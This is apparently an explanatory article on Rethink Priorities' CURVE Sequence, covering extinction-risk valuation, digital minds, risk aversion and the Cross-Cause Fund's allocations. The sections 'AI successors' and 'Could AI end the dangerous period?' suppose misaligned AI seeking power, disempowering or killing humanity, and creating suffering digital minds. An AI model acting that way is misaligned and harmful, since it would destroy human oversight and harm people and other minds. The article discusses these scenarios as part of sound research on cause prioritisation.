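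The hopeful view is more convincing if humanity stays on Earth, where its main effect so far has been to reduce the number of wild animals. The fear of spreading suffering applies if humanity settles space, as it does on the cubic path.

Farmed animals enter the calculation differently because most of them would disappear along with the people who keep them. Each living person is matched by three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish. In the model's present-year unit, each person contributes 0.85 quality-adjusted life years. If farmed animals averaged about −0.05 each on the same scale, they would cancel the human contribution, and 2023 would have had no net value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect factory farming to decline as moral concern grows and substitutes get cheaper, though they note that meat consumption per person has risen for more than fifty years.

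### Digital minds

AI systems could change these totals faster than animals could, because software is easy to copy. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) projects how many digital candidates for moral concern there might be. It counts a system as a digital mind if it shows enough of five observable traits: stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. The definition leaves open whether the system feels anything.

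Shiller uses two methods. The first estimates how widely people will adopt digital minds for each possible use, such as virtual friends, office workers and characters in simulations. The second projects the world's supply of AI computing power and assumes that digital minds run on 0.01% of it in the moderate case and 0.1% in the optimistic case, which also assumes faster growth in computing power.

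| Year | Uses, median | Uses, 97.5th percentile | Computing power, moderate | Computing power, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 13.8 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 43 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion | 249 billion |

If digital minds in 2045 had an average welfare of 0.1 quality-adjusted life years a year, they would add only about 0.013 present-year units at the median estimate of their number, but 3.7 at the largest estimate, 249 billion. If their average welfare were −0.1, those 249 billion minds would subtract 3.7 units and make the year bad overall, unless people's lives had improved a great deal.

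The counts are also a poor measure of experience. Shiller assumes a virtual friend is active for about six hours a week, so a billion of them would have far fewer waking hours than a billion people.

Muñoz Morán has since worked on the separate question of whether any of these systems could have welfare, co-writing *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026). The paper combines 13 views of what consciousness requires. Some are scientific theories, and others are looser ideas, such as that a system is conscious if it seems like a person. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 indicators, such as an internal representation of itself. The researchers use the relevant indicators to calculate a probability of consciousness under each view, then average the results, giving more weight to the views that experts find more plausible.

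The evidence was against consciousness in the large language models of 2024, though not decisively, and on some of the 13 views it was in favour. It was much more strongly against consciousness in simpler systems such as ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, and strongly in favour of consciousness in chickens. Shiller and colleagues urge caution about the exact probabilities, and AI has advanced a long way since 2024. For now, their result gives more reason to include farmed birds than chatbots in the value of a year.

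A conscious AI could still enjoy its existence, suffer from it or find it neutral. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution may have made animals' pain more intense than their pleasure. Designed minds would not face that pressure, and a designer who cared even slightly could make them content. Mogensen notes the opposite worry, that humanity's treatment of animals suggests people may also mistreat minds they regard mainly as tools.

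### AI successors

If an AI system killed everyone and survived, a_t would be the value of the world it ran. Suppose a year with humans would have been worth 1. If a year under the AI is worth 0.4, the loss from extinction is 0.6 a year, less than the model assumes. If the AI, or the minds it creates, suffer enough to make the year worth −0.4, the loss is 1.4. If the AI feels nothing, creates no sentient beings and leaves no animals alive, a_t is zero, as in the original model, unless the AI's achievements have value of their own.

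Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that some definitions of humanity already allow for a valuable successor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Under such definitions, an AI that killed and replaced our species might count as humanity, in which case humanity would not have gone extinct. In the model, this would lower the extinction risk, r_t, without any judgement about the value of the AI's existence. Two people could therefore give the same figure for extinction risk but mean different events.

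Torres denies that a flourishing successor would make up for the loss. Torres thinks extinction is bad because of the suffering and early deaths of the people who go through it, and that the absence of later generations is not a further harm. Torres doubts the arguments that superintelligence will kill everyone, but thinks that the deaths of more than eight billion people would be reason enough to prevent it. The model instead counts the years that people would have lived, most of them belonging to people not yet born, and leaves out the terror and pain of dying. Because of that omission, a negative value of mitigation would not justify killing anyone, and Torres notes that almost everyone who thinks an empty world would be better rejects violent ways of bringing it about.

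Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that an AI with goals its makers never intended would probably be a worse successor than our own descendants. It might create vast numbers of digital minds to serve its goals, without caring about their welfare. This gives even pessimists a reason to prevent extinction by AI. The earlier action was worth −2.3 present years when later human years were worth −0.1. If all the extinction risk comes from an AI under which every year would be worth −0.3, human survival improves each later year by 0.2, and the action is worth about 6.3 present years. This result depends on the future being less bad under human control than under the AI. Humanity's treatment of farmed animals is a reason to doubt that, but an AI with arbitrary goals would have no particular reason to do better.

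## What does the model imply for spending on extinction risk and AI risk?

Muñoz Morán concludes in the Rethink Priorities post that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value only in some scenarios, each of which requires a whole set of assumptions. In others, its value is comparable to or lower than that of the alternatives. Muñoz Morán does not rank causes, and adds that no single estimate deserves much confidence.

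### From present years to budgets

The model estimates the value of an action that removes a given fraction of the risk, but not what the action would cost. To compare that value with other spending, a donor needs to know how much good money does elsewhere. In Tarsney's comparison, $1 million of public health spending buys about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, or one for every $100. At that price, one present-year unit is worth $680 billion.

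The action that removes 0.01% of the risk for five years lowers the chance of extinction by about one in a million. The table gives the budget at which that action would do as much good as spending the same amount on health.

| Value path | Constant risk | Time of Perils |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $340 million | $6 billion |
| Linear | $1.8 billion | $620 billion |
| Quadratic | $17 billion | $124 trillion |
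| Cubic | $230 billion | $37,000 trillion |
| Logistic | $122 trillion | $5,900 trillion |

If value stays constant, the action is worth 3.4 million quality-adjusted life years under constant risk and about 60 million under the Time of Perils. If value grows cubically under the Time of Perils, the action is worth about 300 times the world's yearly economic output, so almost any price would be worth paying.

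Nobody could spend billions on health at $100 per life year, because the best opportunities would run out, so the comparison is more useful for a small grant. If value is constant, a $1 million grant would match health spending by lowering the chance of extinction by about 1 in 300 million under constant risk, or 1 in 5.4 billion under the Time of Perils.

Whether a grant can do that is mostly guesswork. Tarsney's deliberately low estimate is that $1 million raises the chance of civilisation existing in 1,000 years by 2 × 10^−14. At that rate, the five-year action would cost about $41 trillion under the Time of Perils. It would be less cost-effective than health spending on the constant and linear paths, and more cost-effective on the other three. To break even on the constant path, money would have to be nearly 7,000 times as effective as Tarsney assumes. That could easily be true, given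 how low the estimate is meant to be, but the model doesn't estimate how much a grant reduces risk.

### Could AI end the dangerous period?

The larger budgets in the right-hand column require later centuries to be much safer than this one. Many people who work on AI risk expect AI itself to make them safer. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, another paper in the CURVE Sequence, examines this version of the Time of Perils and finds that the case for putting existential risk above everything else needs four claims:

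1. Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it.
2. Transformative AI, if it is aligned (if it has the goals its makers meant it to have), will bring the risk down to a very low level and keep it there.
3. Lower risk will lead to a very long and very large future of positive value.
4. Morality makes it overwhelmingly important to bring that future about.

Bernard breaks these into 18 premises. The first five come from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI could take power from humanity: people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, they will have strong reasons to deploy them, aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones, some misaligned systems will seek power, and some of those will permanently disempower humanity. A sixth is that other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, are serious but will not wipe out humanity before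 aligned AI arrives.

A world where AI rules over living people would be an existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense, but it would not count as extinction in the model. Bernard cites a forecasting tournament in which both experts and skilled general forecasters thought AI was ten to a hundred times less likely to cause extinction than to cause a global catastrophe. Using a general figure for "AI risk" in the model therefore probably overstates r_t.

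The second claim holds only if the other dangers are solvable, AI can solve them, and they stay solved indefinitely. Bernard lists several ways this could fail. AI might make people richer without making them safer, or it might accelerate dangerous work in fields such as bioengineering beyond anyone's ability to manage the results. Humanity might also get through this period with AI's help and then fail at a later filter. On the other hand, settling space or some other technology might end the dangerous period without AI.

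Bernard assigns no probabilities to the premises but thinks a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable, and that anyone relying on it alone must be willing to base decisions on probabilities below 1%. For the whole argument to have a probability of 1%, its 18 premises would need to average about 77%, each given the ones before it. At 90% each, the total is 15%. Bernard also accepts that some of the premises may be unnecessary, so the argument's probability could be higher still.

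The low credence is also for the Time of Perils combined with a moral theory, a large population and a particular role for AI. Muñoz Morán's Time of Perils scenarios require only that risk fall to about 1% a century, by any route. A person could reject Bernard's version and still give those scenarios a credence of 10% or 20%.

### Reducing the danger from AI or postponing it

The model works in years, so a user can assign the risk from AI to the years when they expect it. Bernard cites Toby Ord's estimate of roughly a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next century. On the generous assumption that all of this is extinction risk and falls within a single decade, the yearly risk in that decade is about 1.05%, nearly five times the report's default.

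If Muñoz Morán's five-year law restricting computing power for AI falls within the dangerous decade, it is worth nearly five times as much as the same fractional cut in risk at the default level. If the law is repealed before the decade begins, it does not reduce the AI risk.

Such a law might also postpone the danger without reducing it. Suppose humanity faces a single moment of 10% extinction risk, and a risk of 0.01% a year otherwise. Delaying that moment by five years gains about half a present year, because humanity would have had a 10% chance of missing those five years. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% without delaying it is worth about 100 present years, even if value never grows. So in this model, a delay is valuable mainly for what people do with the time. If five years of extra safety research lowered the risk from 10% to just 9.995%, the value of the delay would double.

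The example also shows that Muñoz Morán's hypothesis that effects rarely last beyond fifty years weakens the case for work on AI less than it might seem. If the danger passes within a few decades, protection only has to last that long.

Benign AI or settlements on other planets could make the world permanently safer. Muñoz Morán doubts that any one project would bring them much closer, but even a small increase in the chance of a lasting change can be worth a lot. Suppose the risk stays at 0.2229% a year forever without benign AI, but follows the Time of Perils pattern with it. With constant value, the first future is worth 448 present years and the second about 8,000. A project that raises the chance of the second by one in a million is worth about 0.0075 present years, or 51 million quality-adjusted life years, which is 15 times as much as the five-year action under constant risk.

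### Making the future better instead of likelier

Jack Malde, posting as JKM (2023), gives the most detailed response to the series in *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*. Malde still accepts expected value maximisation but is less sure that it makes existential risk the top priority. After reading Muñoz Morán and Bernard, Malde thinks the case for reducing existential risk may be overwhelming only if value grows fast, there are few dangerous periods, and actions have lasting effects. Malde thinks this combination may be unlikely.

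The third condition, persistence, is weaker than the other two. Muñoz Morán tentatively concludes that great value requires fairly high persistence, but under the Time of Perils with cubic value, even the one-year action is worth 10,900 present years, and longer persistence multiplies that figure.

Malde also finds gaps in the series, and the main one concerns which actions have lasting effects. Extinction is permanent, but preventing one catastrophe doesn't stop humanity from dying out in the next. Malde suggests looking for other events that permanently set the course of the future. One might be the creation of artificial general intelligence, if whoever builds it first can lock in their values. Malde would prefer that the United States build it first rather than a totalitarian state. Another might be the creation of artificial minds whose level of welfare is hard to change afterwards.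 Malde acknowledges that improving the future's course achieves little if humanity dies out soon anyway.

The report leaves out actions of this kind. Muñoz Morán notes that an intervention could improve the value path and leave the risk alone, and that this deserves a separate analysis. The equation can already describe the simplest case. If an action raises the value of every future year by a fraction g, then

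E(M) = g × E(w).

Removing 0.01% of extinction risk for five years is worth about 1.1 millionths of E(w), the expected value of the future. Making every future year 0.01% better is worth about 90 times as much. Both gains are proportional to the value of the future, so the size of that value doesn't affect this comparison, though it matters a lot when comparing work on extinction risk with work on global health.

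The size of the gain depends on the improvement being permanent. If the next five years are 0.01% better and later ones are unchanged, the gain is only 0.0005 present years. The five-year cut in risk is worth the same when risk and value are constant, but about 100 million times more under the Time of Perils with cubic value. A temporary cut in risk can have permanent results because people who survive go on to have descendants, while a temporary improvement in people's lives usually has no lasting effect.

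Survival alone can also add only so much value. Removing a 20% extinction risk from the perilous century would raise the value of the future by about a quarter, whereas the value would double if humanity achieved its full potential instead of half of it. People who think survival is likely but a good future is not would therefore gain more by improving the future, provided they can find an improvement that lasts. Malde asks for research on this, citing Ord's work on "speed-ups" and "enhancements", and warns that turning away from existential risk also leaves hard questions, such as whether health programmes might harm animals more than they help people.

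Malde ends up still pointing people towards existential risk, "albeit with a bit more trepidation".

### Attitudes to risk

The five-year action has about a one in a million chance of changing the outcome. If there is also only a 1% chance that the future follows the Time of Perils with cubic value, the chance that the action both saves humanity and leads to that future is about 1 in 90 million. Expected value maximisation still favours the action because the payoff is large enough. This willingness to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one is called fanaticism, and many people who otherwise like expected value find it hard to accept.

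Rethink Priorities uses three kinds of risk aversion that Laura Duffy examined in the CURVE Sequence. The first gives extra weight to the worst states of the world, which is the same caution that made extinction look better in Pettigrew's example. The second disfavors actions that may achieve nothing or do harm, so it counts heavily against an action with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The third disfavors acting on unknown probabilities, and the probabilities of extinction are among the least well known.

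According to Malde's summary, Duffy found that campaigns to free hens from cages are cost-effective under nearly every reasonable type and level of risk aversion, while the ranking of other causes depends on which type and level is used. Hayley Clatterbuck studied a similar choice, between helping huge numbers of insects that may not be sentient and helping smaller numbers of chickens or people that almost certainly are. One kind of risk aversion favoured helping the insects and two weighed against it, so risk aversion alone does not settle whether to support work with a small chance of a large benefit.

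Another option is to leave out the far future. In a second CURVE paper, Duffy counted only the next few generations and found that work on existential risk might not be orders of magnitude better than the best opportunities elsewhere. If only the first 100 years count in Muñoz Morán's model, the five-year action is worth about 670,000 quality-adjusted life years and breaks even at $67 million. A $1 million grant would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 60 million to break even. This standard is harder to meet, but it does not depend on low risk or growth after this century.

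Malde thinks the alternatives to expected value have worse problems. Risk aversion can lead to plainly bad decisions and may not even avoid fanaticism. Contractualism, which is discussed in another CURVE paper, can favour spending a billion dollars to save one life for certain over spending it to almost certainly save far more. Malde would rather give each theory a probability and choose the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. Under that rule, a theory on which the stakes are astronomical can determine the choice even if its probability is low.

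### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. It gives the money to eight existing funds, including one each for AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear weapons policy. Rethink Priorities lists the CURVE Sequence among the research behind the Cross-Cause Fund.

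At launch the fund's model used 14 worldviews. Each combines views on the importance of different people and animals, an attitude to risk, and a weight for effects in each of six periods, from the first five years to everything beyond 500 years. To score a recipient under a worldview, the model multiplies the recipient's effects in each period by these weights and adds the results.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* includes an example in which only people matter and effects beyond 500 years count a tenth as much as immediate ones. The table shows the scores for a risk-neutral donor and for one who distrusts the most optimistic results. The second donor gives simulated outcomes full weight up to the 97.5th percentile, then rapidly reduces the weight to 1% at the 99th.

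| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score without the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Longview nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| Longview AI fund | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The risk-neutral donor gives the first $10 million to biosecurity. Averting extinction adds about 10^32 life years to the last period, so GiveWell would be the better choice only if the weight on that period were below about 2 × 10^−28. In practice, any weight above zero favors biosecurity. In Muñoz Morán's report, the entire future under the Time of Perils with cubic value is worth about 3 × 10^20 quality-adjusted life years, so the fund's model must include far longer or more populous futures.

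The sceptical donor gives everything to GiveWell. The catastrophe funds' scores turn negative because some of their grants might raise the risk of extinction, and the donor's rule gives less weight to the best outcomes without doing the same to the worst. On a plain average, the AI fund's grants still do a great deal of good, so its negative score does not mean that they are expected to do harm.

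If a donor has 20% credence in the risk-neutral view and 80% in the sceptical one, the split of $10 million depends on how the donor combines them. If each view controls its own share of the money, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. Under the averaging rule that Malde favours, biosecurity gets all of it. The fund first mixed nine such methods, and a later version, described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, uses six.

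In answering questions about the launch, Duffy explains that the model largely adopts the Time of Perils view. Duffy considers this a weakness, since risk might stay flat or rise and fall repeatedly, and would like to add other patterns. Adding them would change little for a risk-neutral worldview that kept even a modest credence in the Time of Perils, because the average would still be enormous. The money gets spread around mainly because other worldviews leave out the far future. Five of the 14, with 30% of the total credence, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away.

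Animal welfare receives a large share of the money. One reader put it at 46% in May 2026, and staff didn't dispute the figure in their reply. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes this to the number of animals, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than the effects of preventing catastrophes. The split among the catastrophe funds is the least certain part of the allocation, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, because it depends on how much of the total risk comes from AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The sums are still small, with a first distribution of just over $700,000, according to Nenadov Webster in *Cross-Cause Fund*.

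The same reader doubted that ordinary animal charities should get so much funding when AI might soon transform the world. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities answered that the model already cuts the estimated effectiveness of all work outside AI by 40%, a figure based on informal conversations and personal judgement. Raising the cut to 90% moves little more money to AI safety and reduces total funding for work on catastrophes, because the estimates for biosecurity and nuclear work are also cut by 90%. Davis explains that making other work less effective does not make work with a small chance of success more acceptable under a cautious worldview.
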